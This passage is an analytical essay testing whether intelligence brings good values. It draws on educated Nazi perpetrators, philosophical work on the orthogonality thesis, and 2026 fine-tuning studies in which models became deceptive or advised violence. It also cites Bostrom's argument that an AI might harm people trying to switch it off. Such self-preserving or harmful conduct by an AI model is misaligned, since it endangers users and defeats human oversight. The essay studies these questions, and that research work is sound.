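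The atomic bomb, the émigrés' most famous weapon, came too late to defeat Hitler, since Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the first test was in July. Scientists helped the Allies in other ways, such as breaking codes, but the scientists who stayed in Germany helped their side too. Hachtmann suggests that universities and research institutes did much to help the regime hold out so long against stronger enemies.

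Germany lost the émigrés because it persecuted them, so the regime's morals affected where able people lived. Aaronson's claim about intelligence requires the reverse, that people's ability affects their morals, and this would not follow even if the émigrés had decided the war. A regime that persecuted a minority with few scientists in it would have been just as immoral but would have lost few scientists.

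### If the ablest did join less often

Aaronson can fairly reply that these objections show his evidence is poor, but don't show that the ablest scientists joined the party as often as everyone else. He claims only a tendency, and if the ablest of those who were free to choose did join less often, that would be evidence of one.

Deichmann's data might be enough to test this claim. The top tenth of her 312 grant applicants would be the 31 most cited chemists. If they were as likely to join the Nazi party as the others, about 18 would have been members, and there would be only about a 3% chance of finding 12 or fewer. A result that low would be real support for Aaronson. However, citations from before 1933 would be a better measure than her counts for 1945 to 1954, which the scientists' careers under Hitler could have affected.

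Even if the ablest people did oppose Nazism, it would be unclear whether intelligence was the cause. Eminent scientists had less need of the party's help, and many were old. Planck was 74 when Hitler took power, and Hilbert was 71 and already retired. Some scholars also looked down on the Nazis for reasons that had little to do with the regime's victims. Hachtmann writes that academics felt relieved when the party's rowdier representatives, whose manners had offended them, disappeared after 1934. A theoretical physicist could despise Stark for attacking modern physics and have no strong view about the regime's other targets.

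Public protest would be better evidence of moral insight, but there was very little of it. *Physics World* notes that few physicists objected publicly to the dismissals, and the German Physical Society formally expelled its remaining Jewish members in 1938. Deichmann's *The expulsion of jewish chemists and biochemists from academia in Nazi Germany* reports that prominent chemists were among the liberal scholars who opposed anti-Jewish campaigns when these reached the universities in the nineteenth century, but that there was no public reaction in 1933. German chemistry still led the world at that time, so a lack of ability can't explain the lack of protest.

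### Dung's answer

The philosopher Leonard Dung answers Aaronson without disputing the history. He grants that intelligence may have helped the scientists see what was wrong with Nazism, and that a superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics. But knowing what is right is different from caring about it, and Dung argues that an agent without a moral final goal would usually have no instrumental reason to adopt one.

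Some of the professors of 1933 illustrate part of this gap. Deichmann reports that in May of that year the biochemist Otto Meyerhof wrote to a British colleague that these professors were ashamed of the expulsions but were showing an unusual degree of cowardice. Apparently they knew what was right and did nothing. Unlike the paperclip-maximiser, though, they must have cared to some extent about doing right, since they felt ashamed.

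Dung considers Peter Railton's argument that moral and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that a system might not easily lose its responsiveness to moral considerations without losing other problem-solving abilities. Dung replies that this concerns what an agent can understand and leaves open what its final goals are. To undermine the thesis, he argues, one would have to show that certain abilities require particular final goals. But if being responsive to moral considerations includes being moved by them, Railton's hypothesis would be a reason to expect such a requirement, and Dung's reply would dismiss the argument too quickly.

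An obvious objection to the thesis that intelligence and final goals are independent is that people do reconsider their final goals. Dung offers two responses. The first is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. But then nationalism and duty would no longer count as final goals, and educated perpetrators would provide no evidence about final goals at all. The second is that intelligence and final goals may be independent in machines but not in humans, in which case Aaronson could be right about the scientists but wrong about superintelligence.

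Aaronson calls himself "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI that pursued wisdom would not kill us to make paperclips. Dung considers a stricter argument, taken from Olle Häggström, that a superintelligence would have to be moral if there are knowable moral facts and sincerely judging an act to be right always brings some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral facts, and 41% towards the link with motivation. But Dung argues that the link is only a rule about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Under that rule, a machine that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone would not have judged sincerely, but the rule would not have prevented the killing.

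A simpler reply is that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, as Dung points out, and Aaronson accepts that possibility. No fact about how often German scientists joined the Nazi Party could therefore refute the thesis. Such facts bear on the practical version, which is about what usually happens.

For that version, Aaronson's joke about angles has an exact meaning. Statisticians can represent two traits as arrows, and the correlation is then the cosine of the angle between them. A right angle means no correlation, 80 degrees means a correlation of 0.17, and 60 degrees means 0.5. If both traits follow a bell curve and the angle is 80 degrees, about 36% of people two standard deviations above average in ability would still have worse values than the average person. At 60 degrees, about 12% would. Aaronson doesn't say how large he thinks the angle is, and able people would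 deserve much more trust at 60 degrees than at 80.

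## From human cases to artificial minds

Suppose historians could measure exactly how ability and good values correlate among German scientists, and found a weak positive correlation. We would still learn little about how machines usually behave unless we also assumed the strong form of premise 5, that a correlation among people would also appear among machines.

### The cluster of human minds

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster. He thinks the personalities of Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we judge by the differences we are used to seeing among people. Someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose, and a microscope would show the same cortical layers and types of neuron. Bostrom grants that differences which look small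 can have large effects. Even so, Arendt and Eichmann would also be close together in this space, and a perfect study of every perpetrator and bystander in history would cover only a small part of it.

A larger sample of people would not solve this problem. A botanist who measured every oak in England might find that taller trees have smaller leaves. That finding could be correct without being evidence about palms or ferns.

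Human minds resemble one another partly because evolution shaped them all. Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent alien that had also evolved cared about food, air, temperature, saving energy, avoiding injury, disease and predators, reproducing, and protecting its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

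Some of these motives are prominent in accounts of educated perpetrators. Göring claimed to have acted out of love for his people, and the careerists in the RSHA wanted rank and reputation. An AI without such motives would lack some of the usual human reasons for joining an atrocity, but it could have other reasons to do harm. Bostrom argues that staying in existence helps with almost any goal, so an AI might harm people who tried to switch it off even if it did not hate or fear them or hope for promotion. The history of the RSHA would be a poor guide to when that would happen.

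### Human variety as a lower bound

Armstrong uses the variety of human goals to set a lower bound on the range of goals an AI could have. He assumes that we can build an AI of roughly human ability, and argues that we could then build one with any goal that some human has had. He argues that this holds even for designs that don't digitally copy that person's mind, because evolution has produced human minds at least once, they are our only real model of general intelligence, and human goals are the easiest for designers to understand and therefore build in. Even this lower bound is wide, since people have included saints, serial killers, self-cannibals and crowds who enjoyed public executions.

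Armstrong thinks designers could then extend the range of values by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they could start with the motivations of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

Armstrong's claim is about what is possible, so one person with a given goal is enough to support it, but it implies nothing about how common that goal would be among machines. He expects the first human-level AIs to come from particular teams, using particular methods and probably aiming for a narrow range of goals. How often AIs have bad goals will depend on which goals those teams choose and how often they fail to give their AIs those goals, and biographies of SS officers contain no information about either.

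Perpetrators add to the range of human goals only if they wanted something that other people did not. An official who acted because he falsely believed his people were under threat had their safety as his final goal, and most of his victims had the same goal for their own people. He differed from them in his beliefs and in which group he was loyal to. If all perpetrators were like him, Armstrong's lower bound would still hold, because it is also based on saints and self-cannibals, but the perpetrators would not have raised it. At most they would show that a machine could be loyal to one group and indifferent to the rest.

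The careerist is a more interesting case, because Armstrong describes a way to turn a means into an end. Someone with a gun to his head, he observes, will work hard at whatever the gunman wants, although his only final goal is not to get shot. Armstrong then imagines putting both parties into one AI. One component measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if progress is too slow, while the rest is clever and has survival as its only goal. The whole system would then pursue whatever goal the first component measured. The two parts could also be modelled on an employer and an employee, with an internal reward in place of wages. The careerist doesn't have a bad final goal himself, but he could be the model for part of a machine that does. The idea is ingenious, but it doesn't depend on the official's crimes, since any hard-working clerk could be the model.

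### What shared motives imply

The similarity of human minds can make the evidence from perpetrators look either stronger or weaker. Perpetrators and the people who resisted them had the same kind of brain and the same evolved drives, and most had parents who cared for them. If their final goals still differed greatly, we should expect at least as much variety among minds that don't share this background. But that difference in final goals is the hardest part of the evidence to establish.

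But if able people are somewhat more decent than others, the reason may be something a machine lacks. Myers and Everett suggest that we might expect intelligence and morality to be linked in humans, who depend on cooperation and so would be unwise to ignore moral reasons. Evolved empathy could also produce a link. Imagine a man who notices other people's distress half the time and helps in 80% of the cases he notices, so that he helps 40% of the people in distress around him. If greater intelligence let him notice 90% of cases, he would help 72%. A psychologist studying people like him would find that the more able ones were kinder, but only because they already cared. A machine that noticed 90% of cases and cared about none would help nobody, and if it wanted to exploit people, its skill at noticing distress would make it more harmful.

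A finding of no correlation among people would be just as hard to apply to machines. Intelligence might push people towards decency while something else about able people, such as the careers open to them under a criminal government, pushed them away from it, and the two influences could cancel out. Only the first influence might apply to a machine with no career to protect, so ability could be linked to good conduct in machines even if it wasn't in humans.

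### Beyond the human range of ability

Human evidence also covers a narrow range of ability. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, and only about eight people alive today are more than six above. Predictions about superintelligence concern minds far more capable than any of these people.

Extrapolating from humans to far more capable machines is risky. If the angle between ability and good values is 80 degrees, each standard deviation of ability goes with a 0.17 standard deviation improvement in values. We would then expect someone three standard deviations above average in ability to have better values than about 70% of people. If the same linear relationship held for a machine 30 standard deviations above average, we would expect it to have better values than all but about one person in six million. But if the benefit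 of extra ability stopped at three standard deviations, we would expect the machine to have no better values than that person at three standard deviations. Both patterns fit the human data about equally well, because almost nobody is more than three standard deviations above average. A third pattern, in which values get worse above that level, would fit about as well.

It isn't even clear what 30 standard deviations would mean. Intelligence tests score people by comparing them with other people, and the scale doesn't obviously continue beyond the most capable person. A machine might also be far better than any human at mathematics but worse than most at noticing when someone is upset, so no single score would describe it.

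### Whether intelligence includes reflection on goals

So far the comparison has used Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which leaves out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence cannot consistently use this definition. The standard argument's two premises are that a superintelligent AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both, but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

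Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program with only the soldier's kind of intelligence can play superb chess, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, so it cannot threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and work out that bribery, electricity supplies or killing its opponents could help it win. They ask why a machine that could do this would not also consider whether winning is worth it. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and may let the child win.

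Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligent game-playing machine could consider the thought that killing everyone would be bad, but would reject it much as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine's only goal is to win games, "bad" can only mean "leads to fewer wins", and in that sense killing everyone might not be bad. The machine would also judge any proposed new goal by its present one, which is why Dung expects final goals to last. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know what they want. He thinks a machine that does know could keep its goal without being stupid.

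He concedes that his reply fails if, as Dung also considers possible, there are moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and must then act on. He is sceptical that there are, but admits that his own argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that a stable final goal like winning games is possible. He also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by Armstrong, in which a developing AI's goals drift towards one of several resting points. Designers would then have some choice over which one it reached, but less than the orthogonality thesis suggests.

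Educated perpetrators have some bearing on this dispute, because Müller and Cannon appeal to the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this revision can make their goals better or worse. Kretschmer, the pharmacist in a killing unit, reflected on his distress at the sight of the dead and concluded that he should train himself out of it. Showing that a superintelligence would be safe would require a reason to expect reflection to lead to good goals from almost any starting point. If Häggström is right instead, human reflection comes from a confusion that a superintelligence would not share, and the human evidence would have little bearing on machines, whichever conclusion it supported.

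### Language models and human text

Bostrom was writing in 2012 about possible minds. The most capable AI systems today are built on language models, which learn by predicting human writing. Francis Heylighen thinks this brings their values close to the human cluster. His paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that no intelligence could work without values to determine what is relevant. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible answers of 500 words, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Living things narrow their options with evolved preferences, while a language model uses patterns learned from human writing, which include people's moral judgements as well as their knowledge.

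Heylighen gives the example of a language model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". Human writers nearly always condemn such killing, so the likely completions are "evil" or "morally wrong" or something similar. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as raw material.

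He may be right about the usual answer to an ordinary request, but the argument has two weaknesses. First, the way an agent tells what is relevant needn't involve good values. An RSHA official planning a deportation knew which timetables mattered and which objections he could ignore. Second, human writing includes Nazi pamphlets, blackmail notes and Kretschmer's letters home. If a prompt begins like a Nazi pamphlet, a model will probably continue it as one. Being close to the human cluster therefore doesn't guarantee decency, because the cluster includes the perpetrators.

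It is also unclear how close language models are to human minds. Bostrom based the cluster of human minds on the structure of brains, and a language model has no cortex or hormones. Heylighen himself holds that such models have no drive to survive or dominate. Their writing may therefore resemble ours much more than their motives do, if they have any. However, Bostrom allows that a digital copy of a human mind might inherit the person's motives, though copying could corrupt them. Training on text from millions of people may loosely resemble this inheritance. That gives some reason to expect evidence about humans to apply better to a language model than to an imaginary paperclip-maximiser, but researchers have to test which parts apply.

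### Changing a model's behaviour by fine-tuning

Researchers can train two copies of a language model differently and compare them, which no historian could do with an SS officer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training on a smaller set of examples. The examples were computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

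Such an experiment bears on value-independence only if it changes a model's conduct without making the model much less able. Domingues and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning eight openly available models on each of 13 sets of examples known to cause the effect. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained control copies on the same questions with good answers, and these copies hardly changed.

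They divided each change in a model's rate of bad behaviour by the largest increase possible. If a model behaved badly in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 44% afterwards, the change is (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 0.3. The table gives the average change for four of the models, along with the changes in their scores on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The last column shows the change in the share of answers that made sense.

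| Model | Worsening in behaviour (0 to 1) | Ability tests (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 | −23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 | −11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | 0 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores on the ability tests. Llama-3.3-70B is a fairly good example of behavior getting much worse with little loss of ability, although it also gave more muddled answers. Ministral-3-14B changed the most, but some of its bad answers may have come from its loss of ability.

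Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case. It barely changed overall, but it worsened by 0.43 on deception, with no loss of ability and almost no loss of coherence. The models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of these questions, so the change probably means that Gemma's rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method altered only part of its unusual design. Each result comes from a single training run and was judged by other language models, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

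Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide another kind of evidence that skill and conduct can change independently. They saved copies of their models at intervals during training on insecure code. In one run, the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment compared with a copy trained on secure code. Its behaviour then got much worse. When asked at the end of training to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it, it could describe a plan to hunt the person down with a gun. The copy trained on secure code said it would end the friendship. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

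These experiments are much better evidence than a list of perpetrators that ability doesn't guarantee good conduct, because the copies began as the same model. But they also leave final goals uncertain. A model that writes a violent answer may be pursuing violence, or it may only be producing what a villain in a story would say. Domingues and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about the cause, and that one explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character already present in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, the experiments bring out a kind of human wickedness that the model learned from text. Like a list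 of educated nationalists, they would leave open whether ability is compatible with stranger values, such as a devotion to paperclips.

### How researchers select striking results

Striking demonstrations, like famous perpetrators, are a selected sample. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Both figures may be accurate, but only the lower one comes close to how the model usually behaved.

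The choice of model also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again, with deception rising by 23 percentage points. But only two of the 12 openly available models they tested showed it in both training runs. A reader who knew only about GPT-4o would expect the effect to be much more common than it is.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) shows how selection can inflate even a careful measurement. It examines three models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports material, which gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects. One test used 50 pairs of good and bad answers, picked by the researchers from the medical model's output, to measure how much fine-tuning had raised the likelihood of the bad answer relative to the good one. On ten further pairs kept for checking, the average increase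 was about a third smaller in all three models. Selection would produce such a drop, but ten pairs are too few to be sure that it was the cause.

As with perpetrators, one well-controlled case is enough to show what is possible. But selection undermines any estimate of how often fine-tuning causes misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cannot correct for this selection, because they deliberately used datasets that others had already found to cause misalignment.

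### Whether more capable models behave better

The experiments show that training can separate ability from good conduct, but the two could still go together in the models people use. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that they do, since more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions more closely. If so, the no-correlation claim is false for today's deployed models. But they attribute the pattern mostly to developers' expensive safety work rather than to intelligence itself.

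Safety training alone could produce the whole correlation between capability and good behaviour. Suppose that 90% of models with safety training pass a test of good behaviour, compared with 30% of models without it, and that capability makes no difference. If developers give this training to 80% of their most capable models but only 20% of the others, 78% of the capable models will pass, compared with 42% of the rest. A buyer could reasonably use capability as a clue to good behaviour, but it would be misleading for a powerful model whose developer had skipped the training.

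Decisions about what to release could have a similar effect. Suppose developers build 100 weak models and 100 powerful ones, and half of each group is well behaved. If they release all the weak models because these can do little harm, but only the well-behaved powerful ones, then half of the released weak models will be well behaved, compared with all of the released powerful ones. This is the same collider bias as in the regime that promoted anyone who was either able or zealous. Published comparisons of released models cannot rule it out, so researchers would also need test results for the models developers held back.

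A test of whether a model's answers match people's moral intuitions also measures knowledge. An RSHA lawyer could presumably have passed an ethics exam, and a capable model will answer such questions well whether or not it acts on the answers. Testing what models do when they have tools and a task to finish would be more informative.

The fine-tuning studies address a slightly different question, whether larger models are harder to corrupt, and they disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and susceptibility. The effects were consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size. The two results may be compatible, because Domingues and colleagues tested models of at most 70 billion parameters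 and used many kinds of training material, while the correlation of 0.67 comes from fine-tuning on insecure code alone.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, models that began with better conduct deteriorated more, even after allowing for size. They warn that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, but it is still a reason not to treat a model's good conduct on release as a settled feature of its character.

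### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

The public seems to expect intelligent machines to be morally good. In the five main studies by Myers and Everett, British participants read about a fictional AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In one study, with 739 participants, some of these characters were described as having very low intelligence and then becoming far more intelligent, Tom through a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. On a seven-point scale, the change raised participants' estimates of Tom's morality by about 0.2 points and of OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

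Participants might have taken "intelligence" to include wisdom, so three later studies defined it as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They also separated moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, from moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. We can reasonably expect greater intelligence to improve competence, but it is much less obvious that it should improve motivation. In a study of 362 people, the increase in intelligence raised ratings of competence by about 2.4 points for both characters, and ratings of motivation by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

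When asked directly, the 365 participants in the final study expected an increase in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They may have assumed that such a powerful AI could do great damage even if it meant well.

The inference may be partly sensible. Someone who has noticed that newer chatbots are both cleverer and more considerate than older ones has some evidence for it, even if developers' safety work explains the pattern. But participants drew the inference more strongly for OmegaAI than for Tom, which is hard to justify. Some of the best reasons to expect intelligence to go with decency are evolved motives that humans such as Tom share, including empathy and a concern for reputation. The studies also used short descriptions of imaginary characters, so they can't show how far people would rely on the inference when choosing a real product.
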